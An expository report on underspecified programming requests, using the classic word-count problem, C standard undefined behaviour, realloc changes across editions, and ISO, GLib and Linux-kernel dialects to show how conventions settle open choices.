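# Underspecified programming requests: what programmers settle by convention and what models choose

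## What a programming request leaves undecided

A programming request describes, in ordinary language, a program that somebody wants, such as "Write a C program that prints the ten most common words in a file." Whoever writes this program has to decide what counts as a word, what to do when two words tie for tenth place, which edition of the C standard to follow, what sort of computer the program will run on, how to store the counts, how to manage memory, and how to handle errors. The request settles none of these questions, so it is *underspecified*, meaning that several programs satisfy it equally well but differ in ways that may matter to the person asking. An *open choice* is any decision that the program must embody and the request does not settle.

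Programmers seldom discuss such choices, largely because colleagues who share their habits would make most of them the same way. Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, now receive the same one-sentence requests and have to make these choices too, often with no sign of who is asking or what the program is for.

A *compiler* translates the text of a C program into instructions for a particular kind of processor. Compilers differ in the versions of C they accept, and the C standard leaves some behaviour up to the compiler. A *library* is a collection of ready-made code that a program can call. The standard C library has functions for comparing two strings and for sorting an array, but none that keeps a count for each word, so the programmer has to write that part or get it from elsewhere. A *repository* holds a project's files and the history of their changes.

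A language model generates text piece by piece, usually picking each piece at random from the likely continuations. One complete answer is called a *sample*, and the same request can produce different samples. A *coding agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It opens and edits files in a repository, runs commands, and uses the results in its next step. Researchers mostly score the code with *hidden tests*, which they keep from the model and which run the finished program on chosen inputs and check the output.

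### One request, 1,296 programs

In the 1980s Jon Bentley, who wrote a column for programmers, gave the computer scientist Donald Knuth the word-count problem, which was to write a program that prints the *k* most common words in a text file, with their counts. *A Literate Program* (Bentley, Knuth and McIlroy, 1986) contains Knuth's program and a review by Doug McIlroy of Bell Labs. Knuth noted that Bentley had left the problem "somewhat vague" on purpose, and he filled the gaps before writing any code. He defined a word as an unbroken run of letters and treated capitals and small letters alike. He also decided to print words with equal counts in alphabetical order and to stop after *k* words.

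A year later Hanson (1987), in *Printing Common Words*, solved the same problem in C but made different choices about what it left open. His program keeps "The" and "the" apart. It also takes *k* to be a number of frequencies, so it prints every word whose count is among the *k* highest. Hanson illustrated the difference using Bentley's problem statement as the input and *k* = 2. In that text "the" occurs three times, while "file", "and", "in" and "k" occur twice each. Hanson's rule gives all five words, while Knuth's gives only "the" and "and". Knuth also printed each word before its count, whereas Hanson printed the count first. Neither man seems to have misread the request.

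McIlroy chained together six small Unix commands, which processed a 10,000-word file in 30 seconds. He also asked a few prominent programmers how they would approach the problem, and the ones who proposed sorting the words were exactly the ones with Unix experience.

The table below lists the open choices in the C version of the request, with a few plausible options for each. A *hash table* uses a word's letters to compute where its count is stored, and a *trie* is a tree that branches letter by letter.

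| Open choice | Illustrative options | Number | Shows in the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a word is | run of letters, ignoring case; run of letters, respecting case; anything between spaces | 3 | yes |
| Ties | stop at ten words; print every word whose count is among the ten highest | 2 | yes |
| C standard | C89; C99; C23 | 3 | no |
| Platform | Linux; macOS; Windows | 3 | no |
| Table of counts | hash table; trie; balanced tree; sorted array | 4 | no |
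| Memory | fixed-size arrays; allocate as needed and release at the end; allocate as needed and let the operating system clean up | 3 | no |
| Errors | print a message and stop; pass an error code back to the calling function | 2 | no |

If the choices are independent, they give 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,296 programs. Only the first two rows affect what appears on the screen, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 output behaviours, each shared by 216 programs. A test that compares outputs can't distinguish programs that share a behaviour. If all the programs are equally likely, even a perfect set of output tests supplies only a quarter of the information needed to identify one, because 1,296 is 6 to the fourth power.

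These numbers depend on the assumptions that the input is valid and fits in memory, that the platforms treat text alike, and that none of the programs has a bug. Real programs break these assumptions. Knuth's version cut words off at 60 letters and skipped new words once its table was full. That makes no difference on the twenty-page paper Bentley had in mind. But McIlroy estimated that on the Bible the program would probably have to skip words that first appear late in the text unless it had several megabytes of memory, and he pointed out that "Jesus" first appears three-quarters of the way through. So a memory policy that doesn't affect the output on one file can change it on another. Hanson's program had a bug. It sized an array by the number of distinct words when it needed room for the highest count, so it failed on the two-word input "hello hello".

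Output tests also don't measure running time. On a file of 47,878 words, Hanson's first version took 10.1 seconds and his last took 3.7, a difference that a user in 1987 would have cared about.

### A definition, and the limits of tests

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) formalizes the idea. Let *d* be a task description and *I*(*d*) the set of programs that are feasible readings of it. The description is underspecified when *I*(*d*) has more than one member, and the requester's intended program, *P*\*, is one of them.

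The person asking for the word counter probably has no particular program in mind and would be content with hundreds of the 1,296, so assuming a single intended program is too strict. A better assumption is that the requester would accept some subset *W* of *I*(*d*), which might be one program or nearly all of them. The gaps are harmless if *W* equals *I*(*d*), but if *W* is smaller, a program can satisfy every word of the request and still be one that the requester does not want.

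Richter and Papadakis also define two programs, *P* and *P′*, as indistinguishable under a set *T* of test inputs when *P*(*x*) = *P′*(*x*) for every input *x* in *T*. Programs that are indistinguishable from each other form a group, and the number of groups depends on *T*. For the word counter, there are at most six groups. If every test file is in lower case, without punctuation and without ties, all 1,296 programs fall into a single group, and the tests cannot show which definition of a word the programmer chose.

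A *behavioural choice* is an open choice that changes what the program outputs or does, such as the tie rule, so a test could detect it. An *implementation choice* is an open choice among ways of writing the program that all pass the same functional tests, such as whether to use a trie or a hash table.

In practice, the border between behavioural and implementation choices depends on who writes the tests. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, gave coding agents a small web application to extend and studied six pairs of alternatives, with hidden tests that accept either member of each pair. One pair is a chain of if-else conditions or a table lookup, a difference that nobody using the application could notice. Another is whether the server returns a task's identifier as the number 1 or as the string "1". The study treats both pairs as implementation choices, but the form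 of the identifier is, strictly speaking, a behavioural choice, because any other program that reads the server's reply will receive something different and might break. A test could easily detect the difference, but these tests ignore it by design.

Tests can also miss things that the request does settle. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark task as three nested sets of behaviour. The official tests check part of what the prompt requires, explicitly or by implication. The reference solution does everything the prompt requires and also contains incidental choices that the prompt left open. In one case, a user can write `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` to send output to a file. The reference solution handles a file name that itself contains a colon, but many of the agents' solutions do not. The prompt gives no clear rule for such names, and no official test checks them.

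Yao and colleagues then audited 4,487 agent solutions that had passed every official test on five benchmarks. AI agents wrote new tests from the prompt, discarded any that the reference solution failed, and re-judged each failure against the prompt. Yao and colleagues found that 1,545 solutions (34.4%) violated a requirement of the task. Tests are supposed to cover required behaviour, so if they miss these violations, a pass is even weaker evidence about the choices the prompt leaves open. Checking everything the reference solution does would not fix this because, as Yao and colleagues point out, such tests would penalise a correct program for making a different incidental choice.

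### Ambiguity, vagueness, incompleteness and contradiction

The word "underspecification" has older uses. In linguistics, an underspecified representation omits a feature, such as whether a vowel is rounded, and general rules of the language supply the value. In machine learning, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training procedure that can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data. The paper showed that these predictors can behave very differently once in use.

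Most of the vocabulary for discussing requests made in ordinary language comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out what a system must do. The field has several terms for an unclear request, and writers do not always use them the same way.

A request is *ambiguous* when its words have two or more meanings. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) discusses a display that must use a small format "for up to 12 aircraft" and a large one otherwise. The programmer has to know whether the small format applies to exactly twelve aircraft, which determines whether the condition is `n < 12` or `n <= 12`. Such ambiguity is one source of underspecification, since each meaning allows a different set of programs.

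Much underspecification, however, involves no ambiguity. Berry and colleagues contrast the word "bank", which has separate meanings, with "cousin", which has one general meaning covering men and women. Someone who hears that Sue is visiting her cousin can leave the cousin's sex undecided. "Write a C program" is general in the same way, because it covers a version with a hash table and a version with a trie equally well. But the finished program has to use a particular data structure, so someone has to choose one.

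A requirement is *vague* when it has borderline cases. Bentley's only performance requirement was that users should get their answer "without undue emotional trauma". Four seconds is clearly acceptable and a week is clearly too long, but there is no exact point between them at which the wait becomes unacceptable. Hanson measured his program, decided it was fast enough, and more or less stopped there.

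In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) call a task description *incomplete* if it fails to define the response to every class of input that can occur. In their example, the original request is for a function that takes a list of integers and returns a new list in ascending order. The incomplete version asks for a function that takes a list and returns a sorted version, which leaves open what the list contains, which direction to sort in, and whether to leave the original list unchanged. The word-count request is also incomplete, because it doesn't define what to do if a file contains only seven different words. Even a complete request could be underspecified, since it could define the output for every possible file and still leave 216 programs to choose from.

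A *contradictory* description contains conflicting demands. "Print exactly ten words, and include every word that ties for tenth place" is impossible to satisfy when a file has such a tie. If the description is taken literally, *I*(*d*) is then empty rather than too large. Richter and Papadakis nevertheless count contradiction as a form of underspecification, because the programmer must drop one of the demands and the description does not specify which. This is a fair account of the programmer's position, but the requester has a different problem, because they have asked for something that cannot exist and will have to give up part of it.

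### Choices nobody minds and choices somebody will reject

A gap in a request may be deliberate or an oversight, and the wording can be the same in both cases. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues, in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, consider a system that must delete a user and send a notification "within a month". If the writer means roughly thirty days and does not care about the details, one line of code that adds 30 to today's date is correct, and building a full calendar with leap years is a lot of needless work. If the writer had calendar months in mind and never noticed that the phrase allows anything else, the one-line version is a mistake.

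Gervasi and colleagues therefore ask whether the writer noticed the gap and whether the reader did. If the writer left it on purpose, any program that fits the request is acceptable, and a reader who misses the gap only loses the chance to find a simpler design. If the writer overlooked it, only some of those programs are right. A reader who assumes the gap was deliberate may choose a wrong one, and a reader who also missed it will choose a right one only by luck.

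That last case can be dangerous. Berry and colleagues retell the story of a requirement to shut off some pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could mean the average over the four seconds, the median, the root mean square or the minimum. The engineers took it to be the minimum, without noticing that they had made a choice. The tank had large, fast waves, so the water could be dangerously high while the troughs kept dipping below the limit, and the pumps would not shut off. Berry and his co-authors, who had not been told about the waves, admit that they saw no ambiguity either.

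Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, allow that developers who write instructions for language models may also leave a behaviour unspecified because they do not care about it, but think it at least as likely that they have not noticed the gap. They call a prompt underspecified only if it omits *essential* requirements and so allows several valid but inconsistent behaviours. This definition is narrower than the one above and awkward to apply, because one must first know what is essential to the requester. It also excludes implementation choices, over which people often reject programs.

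As the memory row of the table shows, Hanson's program checks every request for memory in case the computer has none left. He complained that many C programmers assume such requests cannot fail, which rarely did harm on the large machines of the day but often did on small ones. A teacher who set the word counter as homework may not care whether a solution includes the check. The maintainer of a C project that has the check in every file would reject a version without it after reading for a few seconds, although both versions print the same ten words. The set *W* depends on who is asking, which a programmer cannot tell from the request, while the set *I*(*d*) depends on the request alone.

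Asking a model for several answers does not reliably reveal the choices a request leaves open. Richter and Papadakis found that repeated samples often all behave alike even when the request allows several behaviours. Agents also do not always stop when a requirement is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) compares agents' work on fully described tasks with their work on versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are missing or ambiguous. An unclear goal lowered the task completion rate by 57.2 percentage points, in part because some agents paused to ask for the information they needed. When the constraints were unclear, agents mostly carried on and delivered finished work that violated them, so the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points while the rate of compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points.

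## The dialects of C

The word-count request specifies C, but programmers write C in different ways. A Linux kernel programmer cannot call `malloc`, the standard function for obtaining memory. A desktop programmer may never call it because their usual library has a replacement. An engineer writing car brake software often works under rules that forbid obtaining memory while the program runs. Each would find parts of the others' code odd or wrong.

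A *dialect* consists of the language features, libraries, idioms and platform assumptions that a community of programmers habitually uses. An *idiom* is a recurring way of writing a common operation that the community recognises at sight. C dialects can vary widely because the standard library is small and the C standard does not fix the results of many operations.

### What the standard leaves to the compiler

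A committee called WG14 writes the C standard. Programmers refer to its editions by year, as C89, C99, C11, C17 and C23, and the committee is now working on the next one, C2Y. Where the standard does not fix a single result, it puts the behaviour into one of three categories.

Behaviour is *implementation-defined* if each compiler has to pick a result and its makers have to document the choice. The `>>` operator, which shifts the binary digits of a number to the right, is an example when the number is negative:

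```c
int half = -7 >> 1;
```

GCC, the GNU compiler, fills the gap on the left with a copy of the sign bit, which gives −4. A compiler that filled it with a zero would give 2,147,483,644 for a 32-bit number. Either result conforms to the standard, as long as the compiler's manual documents it.

Behaviour is *unspecified* if the standard allows several results and the compiler may pick any of them, without documenting the choice or making it the same way twice:

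```c
int next(void) { static int n = 0; return ++n; }

printf("%d %d\n", next(), next());
```

Each call to `next` returns a number one higher than the last. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so this prints either "1 2" or "2 1".

Behaviour is *undefined* if the standard places no requirement on the result. In the next example, `p` is a *pointer*, which holds a memory address, and `*p` reads the number stored there. A null pointer points at nothing, and reading through one is undefined.

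```c
int get_count(int *p)
{
    int count = *p;
    if (p == NULL)
        return 0;
    return count;
}
```

The function reads through `p` before checking whether it is null. Since a valid program never reads through a null pointer, the compiler may treat the check as redundant and delete it. Anyone reading the source would then see a check that the compiled program lacks. Linux kernel developers turn this optimisation off with the GCC option `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, so the same code keeps its check in the kernel but may lose it in other programs.

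Kell (2017), in *Some Were Meant for C*, argues that such behaviour is undefined because no single response to an error like reading through a null pointer would suit every machine, down to the smallest embedded device. He argues that speed is not the reason. He thinks compilers could insert a test that stops the program cleanly and still get most of the same optimisations, but admits this is speculation until somebody builds such a compiler.

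*Undefined behaviour in C23* (Ward, 2025) points to a table of 221 numbered cases of undefined behaviour. Some are famous sources of security holes, and others are merely strange, such as a source file that does not end with a newline. The committee is working through the list. By March 2026 it had voted in changes that remove 36 cases from C2Y, including the missing newline, according to *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026).

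### The same call under successive editions

New editions of the C standard mostly add features. C99 let programmers declare variables in the middle of a block, and C23 added `strdup`, a string-copying function that Unix programmers had used for decades. But a new edition can also change what old code means. Up to C17, `int add();` declared a function without specifying what arguments it takes. In C23 it means that the function takes none, so a program that then calls `add(word)` no longer compiles.

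The function `realloc`, which resizes a block of memory, has had a worse time. A word counter might use it to trim its table to the right size after reading the last word. If the file is empty, the right size is zero:

```c
struct entry *q = realloc(p, 0);
if (q == NULL)
    free(p);
```

The function `free` releases a block of memory. The code above is correct under C99. The Austin Group, which maintains the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, explains that C99 requires `realloc(p, 0)` either to return a block of size zero or to return a null pointer and leave the old block unchanged. But some implementations free the old block and return a null pointer. On those implementations, the code frees the same block twice. Attackers can sometimes exploit this error, which is called a double free.

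*Zero-size Reallocations are Undefined Behavior* (Seacord, 2019) tabulates what systems did when asked to resize a block to zero bytes. IBM's AIX and z/OS, Microsoft's compiler, and glibc (the C library on most Linux systems) freed the block and returned a null pointer. BSD systems returned a null pointer only when the allocation failed, and then kept the old block. C17 had allowed both behaviors by making it implementation-defined whether the old block was freed. Confusion continued, and NCC Group's *C Language Standards Update* (2020) notes that even the Linux manual page contained a double free. The committee unanimously adopted Seacord's proposal to make the call undefined, and C23 includes the change.

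So three lines that were correct in C99 became platform-dependent in C17 and undefined in C23, but a Linux programmer may not notice. In the patch *manual: Document deviation of realloc*, Poyarekar proposed telling glibc users that the call is undefined in the new standard but well defined in glibc, which means that code relying on this behaviour is written in glibc's dialect rather than ISO C.

The argument has since started again. Colomar (2026), in *n3752, alx-0029r8*, defends a proposal to restore the traditional BSD behaviour. David Svoboda, another committee member, warned him that some members knew how the call worked in C17, some only in C99 and some only in C89. Colomar replied that the wording in all those editions was so inconsistent that only the behaviour of real implementations mattered. His main evidence that the change is safe is that gnulib, a widely used collection of portable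 code, adopted it in 2024 and nobody has reported a problem. Svoboda was "very skeptical" that old code would migrate so easily, and doubted that Microsoft would change its compiler. The POSIX maintainers are more sympathetic and generally favour tightening the rules on zero-size allocations, according to a message in the thread *alx-0029r8* (2025).

### What expert programmers believe

If committee members remember different rules for one function, other programmers probably do too. The best evidence comes from Cerberus, a University of Cambridge project to describe C mathematically, whose researchers needed to know which dialect to describe. *What is C in practice?* (Memarian and Sewell, 2016) reports the results of the project's 2015 survey, which had 15 questions about memory and pointers and received 323 responses. Respondents could tick several kinds of expertise, and 230 ticked systems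 programming, 70 the C standard and 64 compiler internals.

The first question was about padding, the unused bytes that compilers often leave between or after the variables grouped in a *struct* so that each starts at a convenient address. On a typical 64-bit machine, a word-count entry with an 8-byte pointer to the word and a 4-byte count occupies 16 bytes, four of them padding. If a programmer sets all 16 bytes to zero and then fills in the pointer and the count, the C standard does not guarantee that the padding will still read as zero. This matters if the program later compares two entries byte by byte. Of the respondents, 36% said the padding would still read as zero in normal compilers, 29% said only sometimes, 6% said no and 25% did not know. 14% knew of real code that relies on the padding staying zero.

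Another question was what happens when a program reads a variable before giving it a value. Of the respondents, 43% said this was undefined behaviour, meaning that the compiler can do anything, while 35% expected an arbitrary value that stays the same if the program reads it again. Most of the rest chose something in between, such as a value that may differ on each reading. These beliefs lead to different code. A programmer who expects a stable value might copy a half-filled struct without worrying, whereas one who expects undefined behaviour might fear that the compiler will break the surrounding code.

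On some questions, most respondents shared a view that contradicted the standard. For example, 69% thought that if two struct types begin with the same members, a pointer to one type could safely read those members in the other, and half knew of real code that does this. One compiler developer wrote that the standard permits it, but in general it does not. Respondents also answered a question about when a program may store a value as one type and read it back as another through a *union*, which lets several types share the same memory. Their answers included "always", "Never" and "According to the standard never; in practice always."

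Inexperience does not seem to explain the disagreement. People who knew compilers or the standard answered much like everyone else, though those who knew the standard were a little more pessimistic. Respondents also reported using different compiler options. By default, an optimising compiler may assume that pointers to different types point to different memory (strict aliasing). One respondent turned this assumption off for old low-level code, while another turned it on in the hope that future compilers would warn about violations, so the same file could behave differently depending on which of them compiled it.

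The sample was not representative of C programmers. The organisers recruited through compiler mailing lists, lists at Google and a well-known compiler blog, and the link then spread on social media. The copies of the form labelled for Linux and for Microsoft's compiler received no responses, although 160 respondents described themselves as Linux developers.

Derek Jones, who has written a long commentary on the C standard, took part in the survey and criticised it. In *A survey of opinions on the behavior of various C constructs*, he complains that he sometimes had to guess what a question meant, and that the people running the survey were still learning how C works. He also suspects that some of the compiler writers who answered did not write C compilers. These criticisms are a fair reason to distrust the exact percentages, and the organisers conceded that one question should have been clearer.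 But misread questions can't explain why some respondents described particular programs that break the standard's rules.

Jones also gave "zero probability" to the project's proposed changes entering the standard, for reasons he called non-technical. He argued that compiler writers had managed well with the existing text, and that people who want a change have to attend meetings for years to steer it through. Later events support this forecast. WG14's *Final Minutes for Feb 2* (2026) record that Peter Sewell, who ran the survey with Memarian, had stepped down as chair of the committee's study group on memory, and that the group was struggling to find a leader. One member complained that he and three colleagues had invested years "for basically nothing".

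The Cerberus researchers also use the word "dialects", for the versions of C that systems programmers and mainstream compilers actually follow. They mean rules about memory, such as whether strict aliasing applies. In this report, a dialect includes more than those rules. Two programmers could give identical answers to all 15 questions and still disagree about which library to use or what to do when memory runs out.

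### What C programmers use

The most recent large survey of C tools and editions is JetBrains' *The State of C 2025* (2025), which had almost 900 respondents from 23 countries. JetBrains sells programming tools, including an editor for C.

| Question | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| C standard | C99 42%; C11 36%; C17 21%; Embedded C 21%; C23 17%; not sure 16% |
| Compiler | GCC 82%; Clang 44%; Microsoft's MSVC 21%; Keil 11% |
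| Build system | CMake 56%; Makefiles 37%; Visual Studio projects 29%; Ninja 12% |
| Dependency manager | none 51%; the system's package manager 28%; vcpkg 9%; Conan 6% |
| Standards or guidelines | none 44%; ClangFormat 22%; Clang-Tidy 21%; MISRA C 10% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer. A *build system* runs the compiler on the right files in the right order, and a *dependency manager* downloads the libraries a program needs.

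The most popular edition of the standard was 26 years old at the time of the survey, and about one respondent in six did not know which edition they used. Use of C23 had risen from 4% at its release to 17%. So "write it in C" gives little guidance on whether the program may use features from the last decade, and a cautious programmer would avoid most of them.

Half of the respondents use no dependency manager. In many newer languages, adding a library takes one line in a configuration file, but a C programmer who wants a hash table often has to copy source code into the project, use what the operating system provides, or write one. At the February 2026 meeting of WG14, Eskil Steenberg said that C has never had an equivalent of Boost, a large collection of C++ libraries, and blamed a "not invented here" mindset. Having no easy way to share code probably encourages that mindset.

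The 44% who follow no formal guidelines may still follow many unwritten ones. The question was about named standards and tools, so a programmer with ten years on one code base would have to answer "none" if nobody had written its customs down.

About half of the survey's respondents were under 25, 43% were students (including those with jobs), and a third lived in mainland China. JetBrains warns that the results may lean towards users of its own products. A survey of firms that make medical devices would surely find more MISRA C and less C23.

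### One function in three dialects

The word counter needs a function that adds a new word to its table, making the table larger if it is full. Here it is in portable ISO C:

```c
struct entry { char *word; unsigned count; };
struct table { struct entry *items; size_t used, size; };

int table_add(struct table *t, const char *word)
{
    size_t n = strlen(word) + 1;
    char *copy = malloc(n);

    if (copy == NULL)
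        return -1;
    memcpy(copy, word, n);

    if (t->used == t->size) {
        size_t size = t->size ? 2 * t->size : 64;
        struct entry *items = NULL;

        if (size <= SIZE_MAX / sizeof *items)
            items = realloc(t->items, size * sizeof *items);
        if (items == NULL) {
            free(copy);
            return -1;
        }
        t->items = items;
        t->size = size;
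    }
    t->items[t->used].word = copy;
    t->items[t->used].count = 1;
    t->used++;
    return 0;
}
```

The function copies the word, doubles the table if necessary, and stores the new entry with a count of one. It puts the result of `realloc` in a separate variable, `items`, because a failed call returns a null pointer, and assigning that directly to `t->items` would lose the only pointer to the old table. Experienced C programmers recognise this idiom immediately and notice when it is missing.

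GLib is a general-purpose library that began as the non-graphical part of GTK, a toolkit for building programs with windows and buttons. With GLib, the function is much shorter:

```c
typedef struct {
  char *word;
  guint count;
} Entry;

static void
table_add (GArray *table, const char *word)
{
  Entry entry = { g_strdup (word), 1 };

  g_array_append_val (table, entry);
}
```

A `GArray` is an array that grows by itself. The third version is for the Linux kernel and uses the same two structs as the ISO version:

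```c
int table_add(struct table *t, const char *word)
{
	struct entry *items;
	size_t size;
	char *copy;

	copy = kstrdup(word, GFP_KERNEL);
	if (!copy)
		return -ENOMEM;

	if (t->used == t->size) {
		size = t->size ? 2 * t->size : 64;
		items = krealloc_array(t->items, size, sizeof(*items),
				       GFP_KERNEL);
		if (!items)
			goto free_copy;
		t->items = items;
		t->size = size;
	}
	t->items[t->used].word = copy;
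	t->items[t->used].count = 1;
	t->used++;
	return 0;

free_copy:
	kfree(copy);
	return -ENOMEM;
}
```

The most important difference is what happens when memory runs out. The ISO version returns −1 and leaves the table intact, so the caller can decide what to do. The GLib version contains no check because, according to GLib's manual, its ordinary allocation functions end the program when they fail. A null check after `g_strdup` would look like a beginner's mistake to a GLib programmer. Programmers who want to handle failure can use a separate family of functions, whose names begin with `g_try_`. Ending the program is reasonable for a desktop application, which could do little without memory anyway. A kernel cannot simply exit, because every program on the machine would stop too, so the third version returns the error code `-ENOMEM` and its caller has to deal with it. A kernel reviewer would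 reject a patch that did not check for null after `kstrdup`.

Using the flag `GFP_KERNEL` also assumes that the kernel may pause the caller while it finds memory, an assumption with no counterpart in ISO C. Code that must not pause, such as an interrupt handler, therefore cannot call this function.

All three versions represent a word as a run of bytes that ends with a zero byte, but the programs around them would treat text differently. Many GLib functions take UTF-8, the usual encoding for international text, and the library can lowercase accented capitals. The standard functions `isalpha` and `tolower`, in the setting every C program starts with, normally handle only the English alphabet. An ISO C word counter that uses them without changing the setting would count "éclair" as "clair", so the choice of dialect would change the output even though the request did not mention accents. In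 February 2026 WG14 voted 13 to 7, with 6 abstaining, to keep working on a proposal that would make UTF-8 text behave better from the start of a program.

Even the usual functions for copying strings depend on the dialect. `strncpy` copies at most a given number of bytes, and if the text is too long, the copy has no zero byte to mark its end. The Linux kernel's documentation says to use `strscpy` instead. WG14's *Draft Minutes for August 17* (2026) record a debate on removing `strncpy` from the standard. Several members defended it as safe when used correctly, and Michael Jones of Google said his company's code contains 30,000 uses of it.

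The versions also clean up differently. If the table can't grow, the ISO version frees the copied word immediately. The kernel version jumps to a label at the end of the function, as the kernel's coding-style document recommends for functions with several exits that share some cleanup. Many programmers learned never to use `goto`, so this looks wrong to them until they get used to it. The GLib version has no failure to clean up after. To release the table later, a GLib programmer can register a function that frees each entry and use the `g_autoptr` macro to free the table automatically when its variable goes out of scope. GLib's manual warns that `g_autoptr` works only with GCC and Clang.

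ISO C may soon get something similar. WG14's *Final Minutes for March 9* (2026) record a vote of 20 to 2 to publish a specification for `defer`, which lets a programmer write the cleanup next to the allocation and have it run when the block ends. Clang 22 already supports it.

Type names differ too. GLib defines its own, such as `guint` for an unsigned integer. A `GArray` stores its length in a `guint`, which on ordinary machines limits the table to about four billion entries. The ISO and kernel versions use `size_t`, the standard type for sizes. Kernel programmers write `u32` when they need exactly 32 bits, whereas the standard name is `uint32_t`.

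Resizing a block to zero bytes, discussed above, behaves differently in each dialect. C23 leaves the behavior undefined. GLib's `g_realloc` frees the block and returns a null pointer. The kernel's `krealloc` frees the block and returns a special non-null pointer that causes a fault if the code tries to read through it.

Engineers who follow MISRA C, a set of guidelines that began in the car industry, would write none of these versions because it forbids dynamic memory allocation. Their table would be a fixed-size array, and the program would have to handle a full table as an ordinary event, as in Knuth's. MISRA C also advises against `goto`, so the kernel's cleanup idiom would need a justification.

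The open choices in the word counter are less independent than the earlier count of 1,296 programs implies. Choosing GLib more or less settles the error policy, string handling and array type, and writing for the kernel settles the platform as well.

### Dialects, styles, standards and libraries

A dialect includes more than layout. If a programmer reindented the GLib version with the kernel's tabs and braces, the compiler would produce the same instructions, and the code would still end the program when memory ran out. Seacord, who now chairs WG14, made roughly this distinction at the February meeting. He described a coding style as rules that do not affect the finished program, and said people in the car industry confuse it with a coding standard. MISRA C is a coding standard, and one of its members told the same meeting that it is completely agnostic about style.

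The C standard differs from a dialect because it defines only what a compiler must accept and what the accepted code means. It allows the ISO version to store the result of `realloc` directly in `t->items`, although most experienced programmers would object. A library is only code that a program can call, while the GLib dialect also includes the habits of the people who use the library. A programmer could use GLib and still check every allocation for failure, which would be legal and harmless, but GLib programmers would take them for an outsider.

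WG14 has declined to settle even the layout of C code. Seacord wanted an official style guide, partly because his employer needed one that day and partly because programmers have wasted thousands of hours arguing about indentation. Others replied that the committee should not choose one style over others. Members voted 16 to 3 against requiring the examples in the standard to follow any one indentation style, and 16 to 6 against publishing a separate guide. Chris Bazley told the meeting that GCC's layout had shocked him when he began working on it, but that he stopped caring once he installed an automatic code formatter.

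Unlike C, Go comes with an official formatter, `gofmt`, so nearly all Go code has the same layout. Google released the language in 2009. It also has a built-in table type and frees memory automatically, which removes several more of the word counter's open choices. A formatter can't settle those choices, or what happens when two words tie for tenth place.

### Rival accounts of good C

Experienced programmers also disagree about which dialect counts as good C. DeVault (2017), in *Principles for C programming*, wants C to be plain and portable. He tells programmers to use only standard features and not to assume that the platform is Linux, the compiler GCC or the processor an x86. He allows platform-specific code if it sits in its own files behind a clear interface, but says that "under no circumstances" should anyone use GCC's extensions to the language. He also discourages clever abstractions,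 and macros except for defining constants, because a beginner should be able to read the code. He would approve of the ISO version of the function but dislike the GLib one, in which `g_array_append_val` is a macro.

Kell values C for nearly the opposite reason. He separates application code, such as a library that decodes pictures, from systems code, which communicates with things outside the program. In C, a device, a file or a structure that the operating system left in memory can look like any other piece of memory, and the program can work on it directly. In one of his examples, a program assembles an executable file in memory. It uses a GCC extension to place several structures next to one another, then copies them all with a single call. The C standard leaves that copy undefined, but real implementations generally support it. Kell thinks programmers may rely on such behavior when the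 platform documents it. He also points out that `malloc` is usually written in C, and that the code implementing it cannot call `malloc`.

Neither essay offers measurements, and much of the disagreement comes from DeVault and Kell having different programs in mind. DeVault's rules would barely restrict a word counter, which doesn't need to be written for a particular processor, but they would rule out Kell's example and the whole Linux kernel, which depends on GCC's extensions throughout. DeVault also firmly tells his readers to use the kernel's coding style. This doesn't contradict his rules, because he is borrowing the kernel's layout but not its dialect.

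## How shared conventions settle open choices

Suppose Ben joins a C project that contains the word counter, and his colleague Ann asks him to "add a function that removes a word from the table". She doesn't say which edition of C to use, how to report errors, or what should happen if the word isn't in the table. Ben probably won't ask. He opens the file that contains `table_add`, sees that it returns 0 on success and −1 on failure, and writes `table_remove` to match. Within ten minutes he has settled every choice the request left open, although he may have consciously weighed only one or two of them.

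Ben had no say in some of these choices, such as using `free` to release memory that came from `malloc`. But he could have reported errors in several other ways that work equally well, and he picked this one because the rest of the project uses it. A *convention* is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when another regularity would also have worked.

### A game with two right answers

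C functions that can fail often report the outcome as a whole number, but programmers use two opposite codes. Some return 0 for success and a negative number for failure. Others return 1 for success and 0 for failure. Code that calls the function therefore has to test the result in one of two ways:

```c
/* 0 means success */
if (table_add(t, word) != 0)
    give_up();

/* 1 means success */
if (!table_add(t, word))
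    give_up();
```

The second test works because C treats 0 as false and any other number as true, and `!` means "not".

Suppose Ann writes `table_add` and Ben writes the code that calls it, and neither can see the other's work. If they use the same convention for return values, the program works. If Ann returns 0 for success and Ben expects 1, his program treats the first success as a failure and stops. Worse, when memory runs out, Ann's function returns −1, which counts as true, so Ben's program continues as if it had stored the word. The opposite mismatch fails in the same way. The compiler accepts all four combinations because both conventions use ordinary integers.

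| | Ben expects 0 for success | Ben expects 1 for success |
|---|---|---|
| Ann returns 0 for success | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann returns 1 for success | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Each of the two matching cells is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither player can do better by changing their choice alone, and nothing in the table favours one over the other. If Ann and Ben each toss a coin, they match half the time. With ten such independent choices, they would match on all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

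The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on such games in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers that everyone conform as long as all but one do. People must have roughly the same preferences, and there must be an incompatible alternative that they would have followed just as willingly if the others had. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

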